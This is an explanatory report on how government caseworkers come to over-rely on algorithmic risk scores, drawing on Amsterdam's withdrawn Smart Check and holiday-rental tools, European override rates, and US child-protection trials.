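# Keeping officials from over-relying on risk scores: explanations, work instructions and training in government agencies

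## Risk scores in government and how officials come to over-rely on them

Government agencies receive more cases than their staff can examine closely. A benefits office has claims to check for fraud, a housing department has reports of illegal letting, and a child-protection service has calls about children who may be in danger. Many agencies sort such cases with the help of a *risk score*, a number or label computed from data that estimates how likely a case is to have a given outcome, such as fraud or harm. They usually promise that an official stays in charge. That official, here called the *caseworker* regardless of job title, handles the case and can depart from the score. How well this safeguard works depends largely on what the caseworker does when the score is wrong.

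### How an agency makes a score

Developers build a risk score from closed cases whose outcomes the agency has recorded. They choose the outcome they want to predict, such as "an investigator found hidden income", and collect the data that the agency held on each case when it came in. Each item of data, such as the number of earlier reports about an address or whether the claimant moved recently, is called a *feature*. A statistical procedure then searches for the feature weights that best separate the cases that had the outcome from those that did not. A computer can use these weights to score a case that nobody has looked at yet.

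Suppose a logistic regression model, a common type, starts every claim at −3, adds 1.2 if the claimant moved within the past year, and adds 0.8 if the office had to correct an earlier claim. The model converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A claim with neither feature totals −3, which gives about 5%, and a claim with both totals −1, which gives about 27%. The amount by which one feature raised or lowered the score in a particular case is its *feature influence*. Anyone can read it off this formula, but not off a model with thousands of interacting weights.

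The 27% means that, if the model fits well, about 27 of every hundred claims like this one involve hidden income. An office that flags every claim above 25% will therefore flag many honest claimants. The tool may still be working as intended, because random checks would find hidden income even less often. Problems start when a caseworker treats a flag as a finding rather than a reason to check the claim.

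The records are also incomplete, because the agency knows the outcome only for cases that someone investigated. If investigators used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, the old cases contain more detected fraud from those neighbourhoods, and weights based on these cases reproduce that pattern.

### Ordering the queue and advising on the decision

A risk score can set the order in which caseworkers open cases. It can also advise on a decision, with a score, label or suggested action shown next to the open file. Some tools do both. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed 13 child-services practitioners at four sites in the United States and Britain and found each use. In one US county, intake teams brought a risk score to the weekly meetings where they chose cases for further investigation. The score was based on factors such as a family's earlier contact with child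 protection and the criminal justice system. A British tool produced a two-page brief on a family that summarized the risks and gave guidance on suitable interventions.

Using risk scores to order a queue is less harmless than it looks. The score doesn't decide the claim itself, but it does determine who gets investigated. If an office receives 1,000 claims a month and has staff to investigate 100, the claimant ranked 90th gets letters, questions about bank statements and perhaps a home visit. The claimant ranked 110th gets none of this, though their scores may differ by only a hundredth of a point. In child protection, the greater danger is that a call with a low score waits or goes unanswered.

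Mistakes are much harder to discover at the bottom of the queue, because a caseworker who opens a wrongly flagged file may notice the error, but nobody opens a file that was wrongly ranked 700th. The order of the queue also influences the decision. Someone who knows that a file came from the top has in effect already received advice about it, even if the screen shows no score.

### Over-reliance and its relatives

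*Over-reliance* means following a score when it is wrong. For example, a caseworker closes a call about a child because it got a low score, but the child was in danger. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a score when it is right. For example, an inspector drops a high-scoring report about a flat because the street seems too respectable for illegal letting, and the owner keeps renting to tourists. An *override* is any decision that goes against the score, whether or not it was a good decision. The *agreement rate* is the share of all cases in which the decision matches the score.

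Those terms describe results, whereas *automation bias* describes how a person treats evidence. It is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and to overlook or discount evidence against it. For example, a claim might have a high score for hidden income even though the payslips in the file match what the claimant declared. One caseworker might never open the payslips. Another might open them, decide that the claimant must have a second job, and refuse the claim. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, would call the first caseworker's error weak automation bias, which they consider close to negligence, and the second's strong automation bias, which they consider a surrender of judgement to the machine.

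On their account, automation bias occurs only when contrary evidence was within reach. Closing the call about the child may therefore have been over-reliance without automation bias, if nothing in the record pointed to danger. An agency can get caseworkers to open payslips, but if the file doesn't contain the evidence, training won't help and the agency needs a better score or a fuller file.

The opposite tendency, to comply too little, is called algorithm aversion. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the two tendencies are opposing forces, and the type of task and the level of automation indicate which is likely to dominate.

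*Selective adherence* means following a score more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. For example, when two claims have the same high score, a caseworker might accept the score for the claimant with a foreign-sounding name but search the bank statements of the claimant with a local name until an innocent explanation turns up. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* examines this tendency alongside automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) describe a similar tendency, which they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon, in officials who accept an algorithm's output when it confirms their suspicions. Selective adherence is hard to detect from totals because the caseworker in the example overrides one score in two, which looks like independent judgement.

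### Silent aids and false prompts

Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of *omission*, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of *commission*, where a person follows a wrong flag. The distinction comes from research on cockpits. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

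Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were a hundred such events over the session. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events on the screen and showed how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could therefore catch the aid's mistakes by checking the gauges and map on the same screen.

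During six events, the aid displayed nothing. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. During six other events, the aid displayed a directive that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. The missed events are stronger evidence of the aid's effect, because both groups faced identical events and only the presence of the aid differed. The 65% can't be compared with a rate for the group without the aid, because that group had no false directives to follow.

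These were students earning course credit who also had to operate a joystick, and nobody's benefits depended on their decisions, so the percentages should not be applied to a welfare office. The general effect has held up in other settings, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in medical work even where people had only a single task, and a 2023 study in which wrong advice from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The evidence on government is more recent, and *Public administration meets artificial intelligence* describes the biases that arise between officials and algorithms as under-investigated.

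When a score sets the order in which officials review cases, the most worrying error is probably omission, where an official misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A low score works much like an aid that gives no warning, and in most queues most cases have low scores. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of risks in medicine, notes that people reportedly defer to the machine most when it rates a case as normal.

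### Why a caseworker defers

Heavy workloads are often blamed for over-reliance, but the evidence is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased over-reliance, and Ruschemeier (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, argues that the risk grows where people routinely make large numbers of similar decisions, as they do in benefits offices. In an experiment with software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found errors of omission and commission, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions made them more common, contrary to what the researchers expected. Pressure may matter only when it leaves no time to check at all. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting errors automation bias, since an unreasonable workload puts them outside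 the concept, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

Checking a risk score also takes effort, even when an official isn't busy. On one account of automation bias, people use the machine's output as a shortcut to avoid searching for information. In the simulator, they only had to glance at a gauge, but a caseworker may have to read forty pages of notes or telephone a school. Jovchevski and colleagues report Skitka's later view that as information becomes harder to obtain, automation bias depends more on effort and attention and less on belief in the machine. If that is right, the effort of checking should matter a great deal in casework.

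Belief in the machine still contributes to over-reliance. In the simulator, students who thought that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did students who said that it let them off-load responsibility. Yet the students followed the aid even though, on average, they underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was really 94%. In a separate simulation described by Aviation Today, a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all of the experienced pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Zerilli and colleagues find a similar mismatch between opinion and conduct among officials, some of whom use an algorithm despite misgivings while others trust it but don't use it. Asking caseworkers whether they trust the score will therefore reveal little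 about whether they over-rely on it.

Officials may also follow a score because they fear blame if they depart from it and are wrong. If a caseworker overrides a high score and a child comes to harm, the file will show the warning, whereas a caseworker who followed a wrong score can point to it in their defence. This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Snow classed only one of her 13 practitioners as deferring to a tool, based on her answer to an invented scenario. In it, the tool had raised five risk flags about a child, but the practitioner's own dealings with the child had given no cause for concern. She said that she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that this answer reflected aversion to risk more than faith in the tool. Consistent with that, Snow found no practitioner who would close a case against their own judgement because of a low score.

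Accountability can also reduce over-reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and Zerilli and colleagues report the same of accountability more generally. The effect probably depends on what caseworkers have to answer for. If a manager wants reasons only for overrides, agreeing with the score is the safe choice, but if the manager may ask about any decision, caseworkers have to justify agreeing as well.

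### When following the score is right

Deferring to an aid is not in itself a mistake. In the simulator, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without it, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts also greatly reduced errors. Snow notes that algorithms tend to forecast better than people, but that most studies compared an algorithm alone with a person alone and did not test the two working together.

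Overriding risk scores carelessly can make decisions worse. Suppose a score that sorts cases into "investigate" and "leave" is right 80% of the time, and a caseworker overrides one score in five without knowing which ones are wrong. The decisions are then right 68% of the time, with 64% coming from following right scores and 4% from overriding wrong ones by luck. The 80% agreement rate would seem to show that the caseworker was exercising independent judgment, but claimants would be worse off than if the caseworker had followed every score.

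Zerilli and colleagues even recommend barring people from interfering with the output of a system that clearly outperforms them. That advice assumes that someone has measured how well both perform, and that the score covers everything relevant to the decision. A fraud score covers only part of what matters in deciding whether a family should lose its income. People are most likely to add something where the model had little to learn from. Snow points out that these tools do worse on rare events and unusual combinations of circumstances. For example, a caseworker can weigh a letter in the file that explains three changes of address in a year, which the model may never have received. The aim is for caseworkers to follow right scores and catch wrong ones, and a measure that only makes them more suspicious, or more obedient, improves one of these at the expense of the other.

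An agency can take five measures against over-reliance, roughly in this order. It decides who sees the score and at what point in a case. It can show those people feature influence, meaning which factors drove the score. It writes a *work instruction*, the written rules that set out step by step what a caseworker does with a score. It trains the staff who will use the tool. Once the tool is running, it monitors their decisions to find out whether they notice when a score is wrong.

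## Two Amsterdam tools and the safeguards the city wrote down

Amsterdam wrote down versions of most of these measures for two tools. One ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals, and the other, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. The city has since withdrawn both, but their descriptions are still public in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a national website where government bodies explain which algorithms they use and how. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers of this kind in 2019, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), and Amsterdam merged its register into the national one in January 2025. Registration is voluntary, according to Bagchi's *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025), a data protection study for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom.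 Each body also writes its own entries, so Amsterdam's are better evidence of what the city planned than of what its officials did.

### Ranking reports of illegal holiday rentals

Amsterdam residents may let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and they must notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report more suspected violations than inspectors can follow up at once. The Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* describes the city's response. From July 2022, an algorithm estimated how likely each new report was to involve an illegal rental, so that inspectors could start with the most likely cases.

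The model was a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the case. The city built it from five years of rental cases, using data about the residents, the building and the report itself, such as whether it was made anonymously. Inspectors saw an overview of the criteria that had raised or lowered the risk for each address, which the city produced with SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

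To keep staff from trusting the algorithm too much, the city also appointed someone to monitor the algorithm and its operation, drafted work instructions, and had employees attend a workshop on the opportunities and risks of using algorithms. The entry gives no further detail, so it is unclear how well these steps guard against over-reliance. If the monitor only checks whether the model is still accurate, they won't notice an inspector who accepts every score, and a workshop on algorithms in general may never mention the kinds of address that this algorithm tended to get wrong.

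The ordinary procedure was probably the best protection against a wrong high score. Inspectors carried out preliminary and field investigations and discussed the file at length with colleagues before anyone made a decision. A visit could produce evidence independent of the score, such as a family living in the flat. The procedure did not help reports still waiting near the bottom of the queue. The city acknowledges that the algorithm substantially influenced the order in which staff dealt with reports, but the entry mentions no spot checks of low-ranked ones.

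The city also wrote that it would evaluate the algorithm extensively in a pilot before putting it into regular use. The entry contains no results from that evaluation, no end date and no reason for the withdrawal, and its impact assessment field is empty. The record for Smart Check is much more complete.

### Smart Check and its three officials

A caseworker reads each welfare application in Amsterdam and decides whether to pass it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. He gave them to reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.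 The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to the investigators and find more faulty applications among them.

Its developers trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see fairly directly how each feature affects the score, and used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender and nationality, and dropped year of birth after a council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected. An application that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

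According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, three officials then dealt with a flagged application in turn:

1. An official in the enforcement department checked whether the application was really worth investigating. If it wasn't, it went to the income support department for normal processing.
2. If it was, a second enforcement official investigated it and gave an opinion.
3. An official in income support made the final decision.

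The city describes this chain as meaningful human intervention, a term from data-protection law for a review that can change the outcome. But only the first official was responsible for judging the label. The second started work after both the algorithm and a colleague had marked the application as suspicious, and the third received a colleague's advice. If the first official let a wrong label through, the applicant had to hand over bank statements and might also get a home visit before anyone else could correct it. The chain therefore protected applicants better against wrongful refusal than against needless investigation, the harm the city had built Smart Check to reduce.

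Applications without the label went straight to income support. Staff there could still refer one to enforcement, but nobody was assigned to check whether the algorithm had missed something. Bagchi warns that people look less critically at applications the algorithm hasn't marked. This is the error of omission that the flight-simulator students made when their aid stayed blank.

Even the first official had a hard job. Bagchi found in the city's documents that 95% of applications are filled in unclearly or incompletely, so an official who opens a flagged file looking for a problem will nearly always find one, whether or not it justifies an investigation. The city also admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling of past cases was prone to subjective interpretation, so the official had no clear standard to check the label against.

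The developers expected officials to examine an application less thoroughly after seeing a low score than a high one, so they showed officials only a yes or a no. They hoped officials would then concentrate on the factors that the algorithm marked as decisive. According to Bagchi, the city's evaluation found that officials did not use the display of factors to guide further investigation.

This is the only published finding about how staff used any of the safeguards on either tool, and it is second-hand and includes no figures. Officials may have ignored the display because they investigated in their usual way, which would suggest some independence from the algorithm, or because the label alone was enough for them.

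The city also drew up work instructions to prevent what the register entry calls "automation bias", and trained employees to use the model's information in their work. In the same entry, the city wrote that the model can pick out applications worth investigating "better than a staff member". It had some basis for this, because internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. But an official who has heard that the model does this better than staff has a good reason to follow it, despite the instructions. The statement remained in the entry after the city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the pilot.

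### The pilot and the decision to stop

Before trying Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for this first version, the share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, so the first group was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly picked out Dutch applicants and women more often.

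The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for the other cases. In tests, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared, and the city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023.

The sources give different dates for the pilot. The Algorithm Register entry gives April to July, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August. None explains the difference. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It wanted to know whether Smart Check treated groups equally and whether it found faulty applications better than caseworkers did.

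According to Lighthouse Reports, it failed on both counts. Investigations increased, but the likelihood of finding an application that deserved investigation barely changed from the old process. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than applicants without Dutch nationality.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. A model trained on a sample with so many suspicious cases will tend to overestimate wrongdoing among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it is much less clear that it would have removed the new bias.

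In July 2024, Openresearch.amsterdam published a more favourable account. It reports that in the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' account, because if investigations increase and the same proportion succeed, the number of people investigated needlessly must also increase. The two accounts may be based on different measures, but Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures that would show this. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it published its data and code, although the city ran the analysis for Lighthouse and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

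The sources also disagree about whether the algorithm replaced human screening. According to the joint investigation, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the algorithm. According to Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. Both accounts could be true if the human reviewer was the first enforcement official, who opened the file because of the label. In that case, nobody screened the same applications without knowing the algorithm's result, so the city lacked the comparison it needed to find out whether the label swayed its staff.

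In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He argued that the algorithm would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. In 2025 Bodaar told the reporters that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

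### Did officials reject the wrong labels?

The city stopped Smart Check because of the model's mistakes. The first official was there to catch such mistakes, and should have had plenty of applications to send back, since the model wrongly flagged too many women. Whether this happened is unknown, because the share of flagged applications that the first official sent back does not appear in the register entry, either account of the journalists' investigation, Bagchi's study or the account on Openresearch.amsterdam. The pilot's aims, as listed on Openresearch.amsterdam, were better detection, fewer false positives, less bias and a more transparent process, and did not include measuring how far staff deferred to the label.

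The count of wrong flags doesn't show how often officials overrode the model, because it is unclear who decided that a flag was wrong. Lighthouse Reports defines a wrong flag as one on an application that did not warrant further investigation. If the first official made that judgement, each wrong flag in the results is an override, and staff clearly did reject some labels. But any wrong label that the official accepted would then count as a correct one. Suppose that 40 of 100 flags are wrong and the official rejects 30 of them. The model would appear to be right 70 times when it was right only 60 times, and it would appear more accurate the more the official deferred to it. If the city instead waited for the investigator's findings, the first official may have accepted some of the flags counted as wrong.

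In the first version of the model, a third of the flags on applicants without Dutch nationality were wrong, as were about 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants. These figures give a rough idea of how many flags an attentive official would reject. The pilot's error rates will have been different, but if they were anywhere near this high, an official who rejected only two or three flags in a hundred would almost certainly have been over-relying on the label.

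De Zwart opposed the project but told the reporters that the city had "taken into account automation bias". That is a fair description of the paperwork, since the city had named the problem, designed the display around it, written instructions and trained people. In October 2023, replying to a report by the local audit office, the city's executive promised targeted workshops and a general online course. It still had to work out how to evaluate running algorithms periodically, which it said it would do in the first half of 2024. The letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), does not commit the city to measuring what officials do with an algorithm's output.

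The evaluation of the pilot is the best starting point for judging the Smart Check safeguards. The register entry links to the data-protection impact assessment and names several others, including one on human rights, but assessments from before the pilot can only record what the city intended. The useful figures are how many flagged applications the first official sent back, how many accepted flags led to an investigation that produced no result, and how many unflagged applications income support referred to enforcement on its own initiative. The work instructions would show whether officials had to give a reason for accepting a flag or only for rejecting one.

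## How far officials follow risk scores in practice

The public record of Smart Check doesn't show how often officials rejected its labels. Published override rates for three other European systems are all about 5% or lower. By contrast, research on child protection in the United States has found that teams often look at a score, disagree with it and carry on as they had planned.

### Three systems that staff almost never override

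Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines what protection the police give her. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the assigned level in about 95% of cases. That figure predates the revised version of VioGén that Spain introduced in 2025.

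RisCanvi rates prisoners in Catalonia on risks such as violent reoffending, and its ratings inform parole decisions. Saura and Aragó reported in the newspaper La Vanguardia in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. The lowest rate comes from Poland, where from 2014 job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), written for the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, that clerks changed the profile the computer assigned in 0.58% of cases. Poland scrapped the profiling in 2019.

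These rates look like over-reliance, but they only count how often staff disagreed. They don't show how often staff should have disagreed.

Staff may also have used their judgement before the result was calculated. In all three systems, an official enters at least some of the answers used to calculate it. A police officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger can answer a doubtful question to reflect that view, and the level will then match the officer's opinion without an override. VioGén also lets officers raise a level but not lower it, so its figure leaves out every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

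The rate at which staff change a tool's results limits how many of its mistakes they can have caught. Polish clerks changed about one profile in 170, so if the tool put more people than that in the wrong profile, the clerks missed some mistakes. It is hard to believe that a short questionnaire was that accurate, so some over-reliance in Poland is very likely. Staff changed VioGén and RisCanvi scores more often, and without knowing how often those tools were wrong, nobody can say how much of the staff's agreement with them was justified.

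### Explaining the score away in Douglas County

In the American counties described here, small teams of child-protection staff meet on weekdays to read new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Staff call a decision to investigate *screening in*. If a team *screens out* a report, the family usually never hears about it.

Researchers have studied three counties whose teams could consult very similar tools, all related to an earlier one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each tool uses several hundred features, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, to predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. None of the tools uses the new report, so the team always has information that the score doesn't reflect.

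Douglas County, Colorado, had reason to expect a risk score to change decisions. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), the New Zealand research group that developed the tool with the county, reported that when researchers scored old reports, they found that teams had screened out a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and screened in a large proportion of those with the lowest.

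The county then randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and let researchers film the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. Those with access to the score had instructions to discuss the report before looking at the score, and then to take the score into account in their decision.

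What a team did next depended on the score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but learned little from those in between. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me", and another called mid-range scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home. This could have helped teams interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score itself.

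When an extreme score matched what the team already thought, the caseworkers noted the match and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. This resembles the "just like I thought" habit that Zerilli and colleagues describe. It means that nobody looks for mistakes the team and the model share, perhaps because both give too much weight to a family's record.

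Caseworkers thought hardest about scores that contradicted their own judgment, but mostly to explain why the score was wrong. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular risks, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team screened out a neglect report with a score of 19 after a caseworker pointed out, among other things, that the child did have food and soap.

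Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool had no information about the new report. Others were mistaken, as when several caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, though the model did not use them. A team that rejects a score for a mistaken reason may still reach the right decision, but its override is weaker evidence of oversight than it appears.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team reconsidered a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both changes increased scrutiny. The true rate of influence is somewhat higher than two in 207,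 because only some of the teams could see a score.

The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them. The county had also only recently introduced the tool, so the caseworkers' habits may have changed since. The wider trial also found small effects. According to Eiermann and colleagues, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

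### Better results without following the score

Low deference isn't necessarily a good sign, because a team that ignores a good score may be leaving children in danger. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills (2025) ran in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and reported in *Better Together?*. The figures here come from the paper's February 2026 revision.

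The trial covered 4,681 children. When a household was first reported, a computer assigned it to one of two groups, and it stayed in that group if it was reported again. Teams could see the score for only one of the groups. Each team had about five members, who had to agree unanimously. They heard the full report read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Looking it up was voluntary, but teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could have seen it.

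Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure. Children whose teams could see the score did better on this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than the rest.

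The paper's most striking result is a 21% fall in hospital admissions for injury, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, but this fall is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.068). The researchers registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them, although most other methods gave similar results. The trial therefore provides decent evidence that access to the score helped children, and weaker evidence about how much.

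The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports, and access to the score did not lead them to investigate more reports overall or make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. In both groups, the investigation rate barely varied with the score.

There are good reasons other than indifference to risk for the flat line in this trial. State law required teams to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no record, and barred them from investigating an allegation that didn't amount to abuse or neglect, however long the family's record. Many high-scoring children also had open cases already, and 30% of those with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year. The flat line also weakens one piece of evidence from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues took the lack of a statistical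 link between scores and decisions as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This trial found no clear link either, yet the score seems to have changed which children the teams investigated.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams work by summarizing the family's history, which let them concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. Meeting notes from teams with the score contain more about family structure and changes in circumstances, and investigations shifted towards children who later turned out to be worse off. The notes are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because the trial varied access to the score, not what the teams discussed.

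Low scores may have mattered most for Black children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than other children with similar scores. The rates were comparable when teams had the score. This suggests that teams did not show selective adherence, which would have meant accepting low scores for white children but disregarding them for Black children. However, the study included only 170 Black children, and some comparison groups had as few as 23.

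The trial did not measure over-reliance directly. It is unclear what would count as a wrong score, because the score predicts removal from home while the team decides whether an allegation needs investigating. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, but they had to simulate this comparison because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide. The study is part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues.

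### A score shown only in the morning

Vaithianathan also co-wrote a study of a third county, in the western United States. Because of a technical fault in the county's case system, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams had not chosen this arrangement, so Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) treat it as close to a random experiment in their working paper, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*.

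The reported effects are modest. When teams used the tool, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and no more high-risk ones. In the regression with the most controls, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate reports in the "low" and "medium" categories, and the estimates for the other three categories were smaller. Even the 9-point estimates are uncertain, because the difference from the "very low" category is significant only at the 10% level.

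The study is weaker than its size suggests. It draws on about 130,000 records, each linking a child to a report, but the main regressions use only 6,845. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. Later in the paper, Haim and Vaithianathan write that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible, so they can't rule out that morning and afternoon meetings already differed before the launch. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the two sessions received somewhat different kinds of report.

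One of the paper's main findings is also hard to reconcile with its tables. According to the abstract, access to the score moved cases towards a less intrusive, informal assessment. But in the regression with the most controls, very-low-risk reports were 6 points more likely to go to formal investigation when teams used the tool, and 8 points less likely to go to informal assessment.

Two other results should be read with caution. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had learned from the score, that they had begun to disregard it, or that the model had become less accurate. Judges in Kentucky also responded to risk scores at first, then largely returned to their old practice.

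Haim and Vaithianathan also examined whether the colour-coded risk categories on the screen affected decisions. They compared reports just below and just above the cut-offs between categories, where the underlying risk is nearly the same. Investigations increased at the step from orange to red, the top category. This fits the attention that Douglas County teams paid to extreme scores, and it is the nearest evidence from these three counties that staff followed a label for its own sake. Yet most of the other cut-offs made no difference, and at the lowest one a higher category unexpectedly led to fewer investigations. With four cut-offs and more than one outcome to test, the increase at red could be due to chance.

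### Three experiments in the Netherlands

In the counties, nobody could tell whether staff would have treated the same advice differently if it had come from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance and a short written evaluation from the personnel office. The researchers told them that the score was 95% accurate. Half read that an algorithm had produced it, and half that human consultants had.

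The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the scores and evaluations always conflicted. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher was therefore following the score over the written evaluations. If people are especially deferential to machines, more of them should dismiss that teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who can sit on such boards in the Netherlands. The third used civil servants from national and local government.

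| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Most participants in every group followed the written evaluation instead.

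The task made this easy, though, because the contrary evidence was in the same table as the score and took seconds to read, far less time than searching a case file. The participants also made only one decision, with no queue of cases and no supervisor who might blame them. The experiments are good evidence that people don't prefer advice simply because it comes from a machine, but much weaker evidence about what tired officials do when they never open the case file.

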